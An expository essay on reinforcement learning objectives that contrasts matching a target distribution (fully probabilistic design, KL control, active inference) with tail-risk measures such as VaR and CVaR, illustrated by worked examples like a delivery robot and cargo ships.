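# Matching a Target Distribution or Guarding Against the Tail: Two Kinds of Objective in Reinforcement Learning

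## Choosing between distributions of outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Most methods aim for the highest average total reward. For some tasks the average is a poor guide, so researchers have developed objectives that depend on the whole distribution of possible results, or on only the worst of them.

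Running an insulin pump is one such job. Suppose that one pump holds a patient's blood glucose at 150 mg/dL all day, while another holds it at 150 for 80 percent of the time, at 250 for 10 percent and at 50 for 10 percent. Both average 150, but 50 is dangerously low. Doctors face the same problem with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over some months. *Exploring the Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Pediatric Diabetes* notes that the test gives no information about acute episodes or swings within a day. The guidelines in *Time in range* use shares of time instead. For most patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, the goal is more than 70 percent of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 25 percent above that range, less than 4 percent below 70 and less than 1 percent below 54. The second pump meets the 70 percent goal but keeps the patient below 54 for 10 percent of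 the time, ten times the limit.

Guidelines like these combine two remedies. One is to specify the distribution of results the agent should produce and penalise every departure from it. The other is to leave the ordinary results alone and make the worst ones as good as possible.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Both remedies usually start from the same model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In long or endless problems, later rewards usually count for less, by a fixed factor per step.

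Suppose a delivery robot has to make two decisions, starting with which road to take. The main road brings it to the halfway point on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. The back road always makes it late but saves a toll, which is worth a reward of 2. At the halfway point, the robot either drives on steadily or takes a shortcut through a building site. Steady driving earns 8 if the robot is on time (the parcel arrives that afternoon) and 2 if it is late (the parcel arrives the next day). The shortcut earns 10 half the time, when the parcel arrives by noon, and nothing the other half, when the robot loses the parcel.

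Dynamic programming, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, solves such a problem from the last step backwards. A robot that is on time can expect 8 from steady driving and 5 from the shortcut, so being on time is worth 8. A late robot can expect 2 or 5, so being late is worth 5. Now the first decision is easy. The main road is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, and the back road is worth 2 + 5 = 7. The best policy takes the main road, then drives steadily if on time and cuts through the site if late. In symbols, the value V of a state s is

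V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, P the transition probability and s′ runs over the possible next states. This is the Bellman equation, here without discounting.

Under the best policy, the robot reacts to what happens on the way. If it had to choose both actions at the depot, it could do no better than 7, by taking the back road and the shortcut. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) uses the word "plan" only for a fixed sequence like this. The paper belongs to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to bring about a preferred distribution of states or observations. Other papers in that field, including *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), call the fixed sequence a "policy".

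| Policy | Returns, with probabilities | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road; steady if on time, shortcut if late | 8 (0.8), 10 (0.1), 0 (0.1) | 7.4 | 0 |
| Main road; always steady | 8 (0.8), 2 (0.2) | 6.8 | 2 |
| Back road; shortcut | 12 (0.5), 2 (0.5) | 7 | 2 |
| Back road; steady | 4 (1) | 4 | 4 |

The backward calculation kept only the mean of the return distribution for each state. This is why it needs so little computation, but it also causes problems with other objectives. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, point out that for many objectives defined on the whole return distribution, no fixed policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

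### Paths, outcomes and returns

"The distribution of results" can refer to a distribution over at least three things, paths, outcomes or returns, and papers do not always distinguish them. A path is the complete record of states and actions in an episode. An outcome is how the episode ends, which here means the parcel is delivered by noon, in the afternoon, the next day or never. The return is the episode's cumulative reward, a single number.

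Different outcomes can have the same return. When the robot takes the back road and loses the parcel, its return is 2, from the saved toll. When it takes the main road, runs late and drives steadily, the parcel arrives the next day and the return is also 2. These two episodes count the same under any objective on returns. Judged by the lowest return in the table, the back road with the shortcut looks as safe as steady driving on the main road, yet it loses half of all parcels. A target over outcomes would penalise the lost parcels even with the current reward, though one could argue that the reward is wrong and should penalise losing a parcel far more than paying a toll.

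Paths contain more detail still. The probability of a path is a product:

P(path) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where π is the policy. The agent controls only the π factors, and the environment fixes the rest. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a target over whole paths by replacing the π factors with exponentials of the reward, so that paths with more reward get more probability. The environment's factors then appear in both distributions and cancel when one divides by the other. A path target constrains how the agent gets somewhere as well as where it arrives.

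Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations, adds another candidate: the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state at each step. Most imitation algorithms match it, according to *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025). Matching it fixes the mean return but not the rest of the return distribution. Suppose a game has two steps, and at each step the agent can press a button worth 1 or a button worth 0. One agent flips a coin to choose a button and presses it twice. Another flips a coin to choose its first button and then switches to the other. Both agents press each button half the time at each step, so their occupancy measures are identical, but the first agent's return is either 0 or 2, while the second's is always 1.

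### Measuring the mismatch

To penalise departures from a target, the designer needs a measure of them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write q for the agent's distribution and p for the target:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the target p is 90 percent safe arrivals and 10 percent crashes, and the agent's distribution q is 50 percent of each. Then KL(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. With the two distributions swapped, KL(p‖q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37. The divergence depends on the direction of measurement, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It also penalizes an agent for being better than the target. An agent that never crashes has KL(q‖p) = ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, roughly the same penalty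 as an agent that crashes 26 percent of the time.

If the target allows no crashes and the agent crashes even once in a million trips, the formula divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) includes in its definition the condition that q be zero wherever p is. This condition is awkward for a learning agent because many policies give every action at least a little probability.

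*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which candidate scores better. A checker accepts three of five possible outputs. The target gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and gives the other two zero. One candidate follows the target 93 percent of the time and produces a rejected output the other 7 percent. Another always produces the first accepted output. With the agent's distribution first, the divergence is infinite for the near-perfect candidate and ln 5, about 1.61, for the repetitive one. With the target first, it is 0.07 for the near-perfect candidate and infinite for the repetitive one, which never produces two of the outputs to which the target gives weight. Most target-matching objectives in reinforcement learning put the agent's distribution first.

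KL divergence also makes the difference between paths, outcomes and returns exact. The divergence over paths equals the divergence over returns plus a non-negative second term, the average mismatch among paths that share a return. An agent that matches a target over paths therefore matches the returns too, but an agent that matches the returns may still be far off on paths. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) splits the divergence the same way for hidden states and the observations they cause, then drops the extra term by assuming it is close to zero. Where this assumption about the agent's model fails, a target over states and a target over observations are different objectives.

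What KL divergence leaves out altogether is how far apart the results lie. If the target is a return of 8 for certain, an agent that always gets 7 and an agent that always gets 0 both have an infinite divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the main alternative here. For returns it is

W(p, q) = ∫ |F_p(x) − F_q(x)| dx,

where F(x) is the probability of a return of at most x. One can picture it as the least work needed to reshape one heap of earth into the other: the amount moved times the distance. The agent that gets 7 is at distance 1 from the target and the agent that gets 0 is at distance 8. An agent that always gets 9 is at distance 1 as well, so beating the target still counts as a departure. The measure needs some notion of how far apart two results are, which returns have and which a list of unrelated outcomes may lack.

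Lazzati and Metelli give two reasons for preferring the Wasserstein distance when an agent imitates an expert's returns. First, it is learnable. Under total variation, which like KL ignores how far apart results are, some problems with S states and H steps still leave a sizeable expected error after (S − 1)^(H − 1) − 1 demonstrations. For 11 states and 7 steps, that is almost a million demonstrations. Second, a Wasserstein distance of at most ε guarantees that the mean returns differ by at most ε, and that the averages over the worst α fraction of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) differ by at most ε/α.

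The guarantee on the tail is weak, because it permits a gap of 100ε in the worst 1 percent of cases, and a gap that large can occur. For example, an agent that gets 8 in 99 percent of episodes and −92 in the remaining 1 percent is at distance 0.01 × 100 = 1 from the target of a certain 8. An agent that always gets 7 is at the same distance from that target.

### Attitudes to risk, and two meanings of "risk"

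Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, introduce risk aversion with a choice between two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain, so both have a mean of 50. A risk-averse agent takes the sure 50, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, and a risk-seeking agent takes the gamble. Most people take the 50. The sure sum that an agent values equally with the gamble measures how averse it is. An agent that values the gamble at 20 is more averse than one that values it at 40. *R2L* (2025) describes a criterion based on exponential utility in which a single parameter covers all three attitudes. Positive values correspond to risk-averse agents, negative values to risk-seeking ones, and the limit at zero to risk-neutral ones.

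Many of the risk measures now common in reinforcement learning came from finance, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) recounts, and the word "risk" kept roughly its financial meaning. Papers still use it in two senses. *R2L* uses it for the variability of the return, while *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the likelihood and magnitude of negative effects. The two can disagree, because a small chance of a very high return adds to the variability but does no harm. Both senses concern how the results of acting may vary or turn out badly.

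In active inference, "risk" has a different, technical meaning. Nuijten and colleagues define it as the KL divergence between the states an agent expects under a plan and the states it prefers. Sajid and colleagues call the corresponding divergence over outcomes "expected cost". The agent scores a plan by its expected free energy, which is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Ambiguity is the expected uncertainty of future observations, and novelty is what the agent expects to learn about its model of the world. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) uses "risk" for the divergence in its equations, but also uses the ordinary sense when some planners in its experiments "take the risky route".

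Arguments sometimes mix the two meanings of risk. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the divergence between predicted and preferred paths, then says that minimising it leads to "risk-averse decisions". This is partly right, because the penalty is heavy wherever the agent often does what the target makes rare. But risk aversion does not follow from the definition. Suppose the target distribution over payoffs is 1000 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.95. A gamble with those odds matches the target exactly, so its divergence is zero. A sure payoff of 50 has no financial risk, but its divergence is infinite because the target gives that payoff no probability. A cautious designer would choose a different target, but the caution would then come from that choice.

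## The case for matching a target distribution

Some quantities are harmful when they are either too high or too low. The human body works at about 37 °C and is in danger at 32 and at 42. Too small a dose of a blood thinner allows clots, and too large a dose causes bleeding. Engineers hold the frequency of a European power grid close to 50 hertz because a large deviation either way can damage equipment or cause a blackout. A target distribution centred on the right value suits tasks like these because it penalises both overshoot and shortfall, whereas maximising the quantity would reward overshoot.

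Supporters also like being able to express goals and limits in a single distribution. Kárný and Molnárová (2025), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, describe an "ideal" distribution that assigns high probability to desired behaviour, low probability to undesired behaviour and zero to forbidden behaviour. A designer working with rewards might need a bonus, a penalty, a separate constraint and weights to balance them. Kárný and Guy (2010), in *Preference elicitation in Fully Probabilistic Design of decision strategies*, say that this approach also expresses the model and the aims in the same form. One distribution describes what the system will do, another what it should do, and the design brings the first close to the second.

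Sometimes variety is the goal. A guard who always walks the same round is easy to avoid, and a program that suggests baby names is not much use if it always suggests the same one. A target distribution can have several peaks, and Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, recommend using such targets to pursue several objectives at once.

The stronger reason to match a target distribution is to get varied outcomes, because an agent that maximises average reward never does better by mixing outcomes than by always producing the best one. Avoiding overshoot is a weaker reason, since a reward can also be designed to fall on both sides of 37 °C.

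### Fully probabilistic design

Miroslav Kárný proposed fully probabilistic design in 1996 as a method for control engineering. The designer writes an ideal probability for every path, with the same kinds of factors as the real one:

P_I(path) = P(s₀) × π_I(a₀ | s₀) × P_I(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π_I(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π_I is the ideal policy and P_I the ideal environment, which expresses the responses the designer would like to see.

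The agent then needs the policy whose path distribution has the smallest KL divergence from this ideal. The logarithm in the divergence turns the product into a sum over steps, so the agent can work backwards from the end, much as with the Bellman equation. If the agent can observe the state, the recursion is

d(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln[ P(s′ | s, a) / P_I(s′ | s, a) ] − Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln n(s′)

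n(s) = Σ π_I(a | s) exp(−d(s, a))

π(a | s) = π_I(a | s) exp(−d(s, a)) / n(s),

with n = 1 at the end of the path. The first sum in d is the mismatch at the next step, between the environment's response to the action and the ideal response. The second is the mismatch still to come, because −ln n(s′) is the smallest divergence the agent can achieve from s′ onwards. So d(s, a) is the divergence to go after action a, and the best policy is the ideal policy reweighted by exp(−d).

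The reweighting follows from a basic property of KL divergence. In state s the agent has to minimise

Σ π(a | s) [ ln( π(a | s) / π_I(a | s) ) + d(s, a) ].

Moving d inside the logarithm turns this into the KL divergence of π from the reweighted ideal policy, minus ln n(s). The term ln n(s) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals the reweighted ideal policy.

Suppose the delivery robot has no rewards, and its designer instead wants 25 percent of parcels to arrive by noon, 54 percent in the afternoon and 20 percent the next day, and accepts that 1 percent will go missing. These targets are the same whatever the robot does at the halfway point. The designer has no preference between actions, so the ideal policy chooses each with probability 0.5.

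A late robot that drives steadily always delivers the next day, so its divergence to go is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. If it takes the shortcut, the parcel is equally likely to arrive by noon or disappear, and the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 2.30. The weights exp(−d) are 0.2 and 0.1, so n(late) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the robot drives steadily with probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. The policy that maximised the mean return always took the shortcut here.

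For the first decision, suppose the designer does not mind whether the robot reaches the halfway point on time, and therefore sets the ideal environment for that step equal to the real one. Then only the later mismatch counts. An on-time robot has n = 0.32, so the main road's divergence to go is −0.8 ln 0.32 − 0.2 ln 0.15 = 1.29.

| Situation | Action | Divergence to go | exp(−d) | Ideal probability | Best probability |
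|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, on time | Steady | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Halfway, on time | Shortcut | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Halfway, late | Steady | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Halfway, late | Shortcut | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Depot | Main road | 1.29 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Depot | Back road | 1.90 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

This robot loses about 12 percent of its parcels, although the designer asked for 1 percent. The target also includes the fifty-fifty policy, and the robot loses more parcels by staying near it. One of the designer's two remedies is to rule out the shortcut by setting its ideal probability to zero, which stays zero under any reweighting. Kárný and Guy point out that the ideal policy can set hard limits on a controller's inputs in this way.

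The other remedy is to express no preference about the policy, which Kárný and Molnárová call "leave-to-the-fate". The ideal policy is then set equal to the agent's own policy, so the two cancel in the logarithm and the agent always takes the action with the least divergence to go. In this example, the agent takes the main road and drives steadily. It loses no parcels, and its mean return under the original rewards would be 6.8.

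The choice of KL divergence has its own axiomatic justification. Kárný and Kroupa (2012) set out the method's foundations in *Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design*, and Kárný and Molnárová explain why the axioms single out KL from a wide family of divergences. Solving two unrelated decision problems together should not change the solution to either one. KL meets this requirement because the divergences of the two problems add up. In *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, Kungurtsev and Russo (2026) replace KL with the Tsallis divergence, a generalisation with a parameter that changes the sensitivity to rare events. The sum then gains a term containing the product of the two divergences. One backward pass no longer solves the problem, so Kungurtsev and Russo repeat the pass until the policy stops changing.

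Kárný and Molnárová also claim that fully probabilistic design strictly extends the theory of MDPs. Their argument that it covers MDPs is sound. For any MDP with a finite expected loss, under mild conditions, they construct a target whose best policy comes as close as one likes to the MDP's optimum. Their proof that some fully probabilistic problems have no MDP equivalent is less solid. It relies on the best policy being random, whereas an MDP with a unique best action in each state has a deterministic solution. But MDPs can have ties. If every action earns the same reward, every random policy is optimal, including the one that the target calls for, although the MDP's objective doesn't favor that policy over the others.

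Guillen Pegueroles and Russo (2019), in *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control*, show that when all the distributions are bell curves and the targets are centred on zero, the method reproduces the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that penalises the squares of the state and of the control input. The weight on each square is the inverse of the target's variance, so a narrower target means a heavier penalty. The main difference is that the method draws its input at random around the regulator's choice, which adds some variance to the state.

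Guillen Pegueroles and Russo's example is a system whose state grows by 27 percent per step without intervention. The state's target distribution has mean 0 and variance 0.2. Over 100,000 simulated runs of 100 steps, the controller stabilised the system. The state cannot follow the target distribution, as they write it will, because the noise alone has a variance of 0.6. Their formulas give a long-run variance of about 1.55, nearly eight times the target. A target that the agent cannot reach still ranks the available policies, which may be all the designer needs, but it does not describe how the system will behave.

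### KL control

In fully probabilistic design, the agent cannot change how the environment responds to its actions. KL control removes this limit by assuming that the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, trace the idea to work by Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen.

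The reference distribution here is usually the passive dynamics, which is how the system moves when the agent does nothing. A pendulum under passive dynamics swings for a while and then hangs down. In each state s the agent pays a cost c(s), for example for being far from upright, plus the KL divergence of its chosen transition probabilities u from the passive ones p. In other words, it pays for interfering. The lowest total cost from state s is

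v(s) = c(s) + min over u [ KL( u(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) ) + Σ u(s′ | s) v(s′) ].

The same algebra as before solves the minimisation. Define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)). The best transition probabilities are then proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′), and substituting them back gives

z(s) = exp(−c(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′).

This equation is linear in z. It has no maximum over actions, which is what makes an ordinary Bellman equation nonlinear. With a finite number of states, a computer can find all the desirabilities at once by solving an eigenvector problem. Linearity also lets the agent combine its solutions to several problems with the same passive dynamics to solve a new one. In Kappen's version, z is also the average of exp(−total cost) over all the paths the uncontrolled system might take. An agent can estimate this average by simulating the system many times without controlling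 it.

The drawback of KL control is its assumption that the agent can choose the probabilities of outcomes directly. Suppose the main road is the delivery robot's passive dynamics, with a 0.8 chance of being on time, and take the values 0.32 and 0.15 from above as the desirabilities of being on time and late. Under KL control, the robot arrives on time with probability 0.8 × 0.32 / (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.15), or about 0.90. No action can give it that probability, because it depends on the traffic. KL control assigns the main road the ordinary average of 0.32 and 0.15, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.286. Fully probabilistic design uses the weighted geometric average, 0.275. The difference is what the robot would gain if it could choose its probability of being on time.

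The assumption is more reasonable where a low-level controller can carry out whatever movement the planner selects. Garrabé and Russo mention an application to self-driving cars in which the divergence term keeps the car near its passengers' preferred route, while the cost depends on traffic or parking. The planner can more or less determine which street the car takes next, but it can't control whether traffic is queued there.

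### Utility plus entropy

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, look at what matching adds to ordinary reward-seeking. They start from a "desire distribution" p over future observations and separate two ways of pursuing it. With an evidence objective, the agent maximises the average of ln p(x), so it seeks outcomes to which the desire distribution gives high probability. With a divergence objective, it minimises KL(q‖p), where q is the distribution it expects to produce. The definition of KL divergence connects the two:

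KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln q(x) − Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −H(q) − E[ln p(x)].

The entropy of q, H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x), measures how spread out q is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising E[ln p(x)] + H(q). A target-matching agent has an implicit utility function, ln p, and gets an extra reward for keeping its outcomes spread out.

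The utility part already penalizes overshoot. If the target for body temperature is a normal distribution with mean 37 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C, then ln p is 2 lower at 36 and 38 °C than at 37 °C, and 8 lower at 35 and 39 °C. An agent with only this utility would avoid fever and hypothermia equally.

The entropy term rewards variety. Suppose a music player has a target of 70 percent jazz and 30 percent folk. Playing only jazz gives an average ln p of ln 0.7 = −0.36, while the 70/30 mix gives −0.61, so playing only jazz scores higher on the evidence objective. But the mix has an entropy of 0.61, which brings its total to zero, the best possible score, while playing only jazz has zero entropy and stays at −0.36.

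Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-peaked desire distribution, the sum of two bell curves with means 1 and 4 and variances 1 and 0.4. They also built the agent's distribution from two bell curves, with free means and variances, and optimised it under each objective. The evidence objective produced an extremely narrow spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective produced a near-perfect copy with both peaks. The simulation has no environment, and the agent's distribution could take exactly the target's shape, so the result follows from the algebra, and the simulation illustrates the formula more than it tests it. In most real tasks the agent can only produce some distributions, and the best match may look very different from the target. If the target is one very sharp peak, the two objectives coincide.

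The same paper applies the split to a long-standing puzzle in psychology. When people choose repeatedly between an option that pays 90 percent of the time and one that pays 10 percent of the time, they would earn the most by always taking the first. Many instead take the second about 10 percent of the time, which lowers their success rate from 90 to 82 percent. Millidge and colleagues argue that this habit, known as probability matching, isn't simply irrational, because an agent that minimises a divergence would do the same.

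The agent's behavior depends on the target. If the target gives the two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent chooses them at those rates. If the target makes each choice's probability proportional to exp(expected payoff), with a payoff of 1 for a win, the agent takes the better option only 69 percent of the time. If the target is over payoffs instead, with a win 90 percent of the time, always taking the better option matches it exactly. So the explanation works only if people have one particular target over choices, and the paper offers no independent evidence that they do. Millidge and colleagues accept that matching earns slightly less in a stable task. They expect it to help where the odds change or contain a hidden pattern, because the agent keeps sampling, and they call for experiments.

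### Exploration and expected free energy

Entropy does more when part of the state is hidden from the agent. Let s be the hidden state and o the observation. The entropy of the observations splits into two parts:

H(o) = I(o; s) + H(o | s).

The entropy of an agent's observations, H(o), is the sum of I(o; s) and H(o | s). I(o; s) is the information gain, which is how much the observation is expected to reveal about the hidden state. H(o | s) is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. Rewarding an agent for the entropy of its observations therefore also rewards it for learning about the hidden state. Millidge and colleagues attribute curiosity to this reward. They contrast it with popular reinforcement learning methods that reward the entropy of the agent's actions. Those methods, which they derive from evidence objectives, explore only at random.

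But the divergence objective scores noise as highly as information. Suppose a robot is about to enter a building with two doors, one of them locked, and has time to look at one of two displays. The first shows which door is open. The second shows "left" or "right" at random. Either display will show "left" with probability 0.5, so both fit a fifty-fifty target for the observation perfectly, and the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer the display that works.

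Active inference's expected free energy breaks the tie. If the agent already knows how its world works, so that there is no novelty to gain, the version with preferences over observations is

G = KL( q(o) ‖ p(o) ) + E[ H(o | s) ],

which is risk plus ambiguity. The agent prefers plans with low G. The risk is zero for both displays. The ambiguity is zero for the working one and ln 2, about 0.69, for the flickering one, so the robot looks at the display that tells it something. Substituting the two identities above gives

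G = −E[ln p(o)] − I(o; s).

In this form, the reward for entropy has become a reward for information alone.

With discrete observations and exact inference, expected free energy is never smaller than the divergence, because ambiguity cannot be negative. Millidge and colleagues say this bound holds only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. But their equation implies that it holds when the information gain does not exceed that entropy, which is always true in this setting.

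Supporters of active inference claim that its objective produces both exploration and caution, so designers don't need to add an exploration bonus or a safety penalty by hand. Ambiguity and novelty lead the agent to gather information before it acts, as in the T-maze, a standard test in which it can check a cue before choosing an arm. Da Costa and colleagues expect the caution, in the form of risk aversion, to come from minimising the divergence.

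### Where targets come from

Writing a target distribution by hand is demanding. Even the delivery robot's target needed probabilities for four outcomes and for every action. Kárný and Siváková (2023), in *Model-based preference quantification*, treat it as normal that people cannot fully specify their preferences, and offer a method that fills in the rest of the target.

A target distribution can come from example data instead of a designer. Garrabé and Russo recorded a controller swinging a simulated half-kilogram pendulum upright, estimated a target from the recordings, and used it to control a pendulum twice as heavy. The new controller swung the heavier pendulum up along similar paths while planning only two steps ahead, whereas the conventional planner in the same survey had a horizon about ten times longer. They attribute this to the foresight already contained in good examples. The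 return distributions that Lazzati and Metelli copy also come from data, as does the reference model in KL-regularised fine-tuning of language models.

The third source is a reward. The designer turns it into a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from physics, in which the probability of a path x grows exponentially with its total reward R(x):

p(x) ∝ exp( R(x) / λ ).

The parameter λ is called the temperature. One extra unit of reward makes a path 2.7 times as probable when λ = 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when λ = 0.1. Because ln p is now R/λ plus a constant, minimising KL(q‖p) means maximising E[R] + λH(q), so at low temperatures the agent is close to an ordinary reward maximiser. In *Balancing Exploitation and Exploration via Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Policies*, Kárný and Hůla (2018) reach the same target by maximising the mean reward while keeping the entropy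 at or above a set level.

In the formula above, H(q) is the entropy of whole paths, so it includes the randomness of the environment. With its original rewards, the on-time delivery robot gets 8 for steady driving and an even chance of 10 or 0 for the shortcut. At λ = 5 the shortcut scores 5 + 5 ln 2, or about 8.5, so the robot favours it despite its lower mean reward, purely because the result is less predictable. If the designer multiplies the target by the environment's own probabilities, those probabilities cancel and only the randomness of the agent's actions earns a bonus. The robot then favours steady driving at every temperature.

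Kárný and Hůla moved from the second form to the first to encourage exploration. They tested both in two simulated environments with 10 states and 5 actions, where the agent had only 10 steps to both learn and collect reward. In one environment, a planner that did not explore did best among the methods that had to learn. In the other, the first form with a self-adjusting temperature came out ahead by about 2 percent.

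A subtler problem arises when a designer converts a reward into an ideal environment action by action. For each action, the ideal probabilities of the next states must sum to one, and Kárný and Molnárová show that this normalisation changes the objective. With the delivery robot, it removes the reward almost entirely. Steady driving has only one possible result, so that result gets an ideal probability of one whatever its reward, and a certain reward of 8 and a certain reward of 2 both have a divergence of zero. Kárný and Molnárová instead normalise once, over whole paths, so that paths beginning with different actions share a single total probability of one.

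## The case for tail-risk objectives

A patient who needs a new knee will have the operation once or twice. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin et al., 2019) uses this example to explain why the range of results one operation can have may matter more to the patient than the average over hundreds of operations. Supporters of tail-risk objectives care mostly about the bottom of that range, because an infected joint can mean a second operation and months of pain, while a recovery that takes two weeks less than expected does no harm.

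On this view, matching a target distribution has two faults: it penalises a fast recovery as well as an infection, and it requires the designer to supply a probability for every outcome. A tail-risk objective never penalises unexpectedly good outcomes. Beyond the reward function, the designer sets only α, the fraction of episodes that count as bad. With α = 0.05, a policy's score is its average return in the worst 5 percent of episodes, which a hospital manager can understand without knowing any reinforcement learning. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 the score approaches the lowest possible return.

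### Value at risk

That score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Banks long relied on a simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), which marks where the worst α fraction begins. For a return X,

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α.

If a policy's VaR at α = 0.05 is 5, the policy returns less than 5 in at most 5 percent of episodes. VaR does not depend on how far below 5 those returns fall.

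Suppose a merchant's cargo earns 5 if it arrives and costs 100 if it sinks. Each ship sinks with probability 0.04, independently of the others. The merchant can load all the cargo on one ship or split it evenly between two.

| | One ship | Two ships |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of losing everything | 4% | 0.16% |
| Chance of losing anything | 4% | 7.84% |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 5 | −47.5 |
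| CVaR at α = 0.05 | −79 | −49.2 |

The single ship has a higher VaR than the split cargo. Its chance of sinking is below 5 percent, so its VaR is 5 whether a lost cargo costs 100 or 10,000. Splitting the cargo makes total loss 25 times rarer, but it raises the chance of losing at least part of the cargo above 5 percent, so VaR drops to −47.5. CVaR is higher for the split cargo. If a lost cargo cost 10,000 instead of 100, the single ship's CVaR would fall from −79 to −7,999.

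VaR is also hard to optimise. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For MDPs they replace it with a series of easier problems. They take the VaR of the current policy, call it λ, and look for the policy least likely to return λ or less. If that probability is below α, the new policy's VaR must be higher than λ, so they raise λ and repeat.

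### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For scores where higher is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy returns at least as much as another in every circumstance, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed sum to every return raises the score by that sum.
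- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score, and the same goes for any other positive multiple.
- Superadditivity (subadditivity for measures of loss): two ventures together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

CVaR has all four properties, while VaR lacks the last. Half a cargo on one ship has a VaR of 2.5, so a cargo split between two ships should have a VaR of at least 5, but its VaR is −47.5.

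Monotonicity formalises the idea that good surprises should not count against a policy. A common criterion in finance, the mean minus half the variance, violates it. Suppose the ticket is free in the earlier lottery with a 5 percent chance of 1000. The ticket can't do any harm, but its mean is 50 and its variance is 47,500, so it scores −23,700. An agent using this criterion would prefer to have nothing, which scores 0. Target-matching objectives violate monotonicity by design, since they also penalise an agent for beating the target.

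Positive homogeneity is easier to dispute. A loss ten times as large can be more than ten times as bad if it bankrupts the merchant. With CVaR, the reward function has to account for this.

Artzner and colleagues also connect coherence with the older practice of testing a plan against scenarios. Every coherent score, including CVaR, is the lowest mean return over some set of probability models.

### A threshold with a penalty

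Calculating CVaR from its definition takes two steps, finding the quantile and then averaging what lies below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, combine the two. In terms of returns, their formula is

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)₊] / α }.

Here b is a threshold, and (b − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return X falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b adds to the score directly, but each unit of average shortfall subtracts 1/α from it.

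We can see why the maximum is CVaR by considering what happens when b rises by a tiny amount ε. The first term grows by ε. The shortfall grows by ε in every case where the return is below b, so the penalty grows by ε × P(X < b)/α. Raising b therefore increases the expression in braces as long as P(X < b) is less than α, and the best threshold is the α-quantile, VaR. At this threshold, every return below b belongs to the worst α fraction, and any other return in that fraction equals b and has no shortfall. The average shortfall over all episodes is thus α × (b − CVaR), and the expression becomes b − (b − CVaR) = CVaR.

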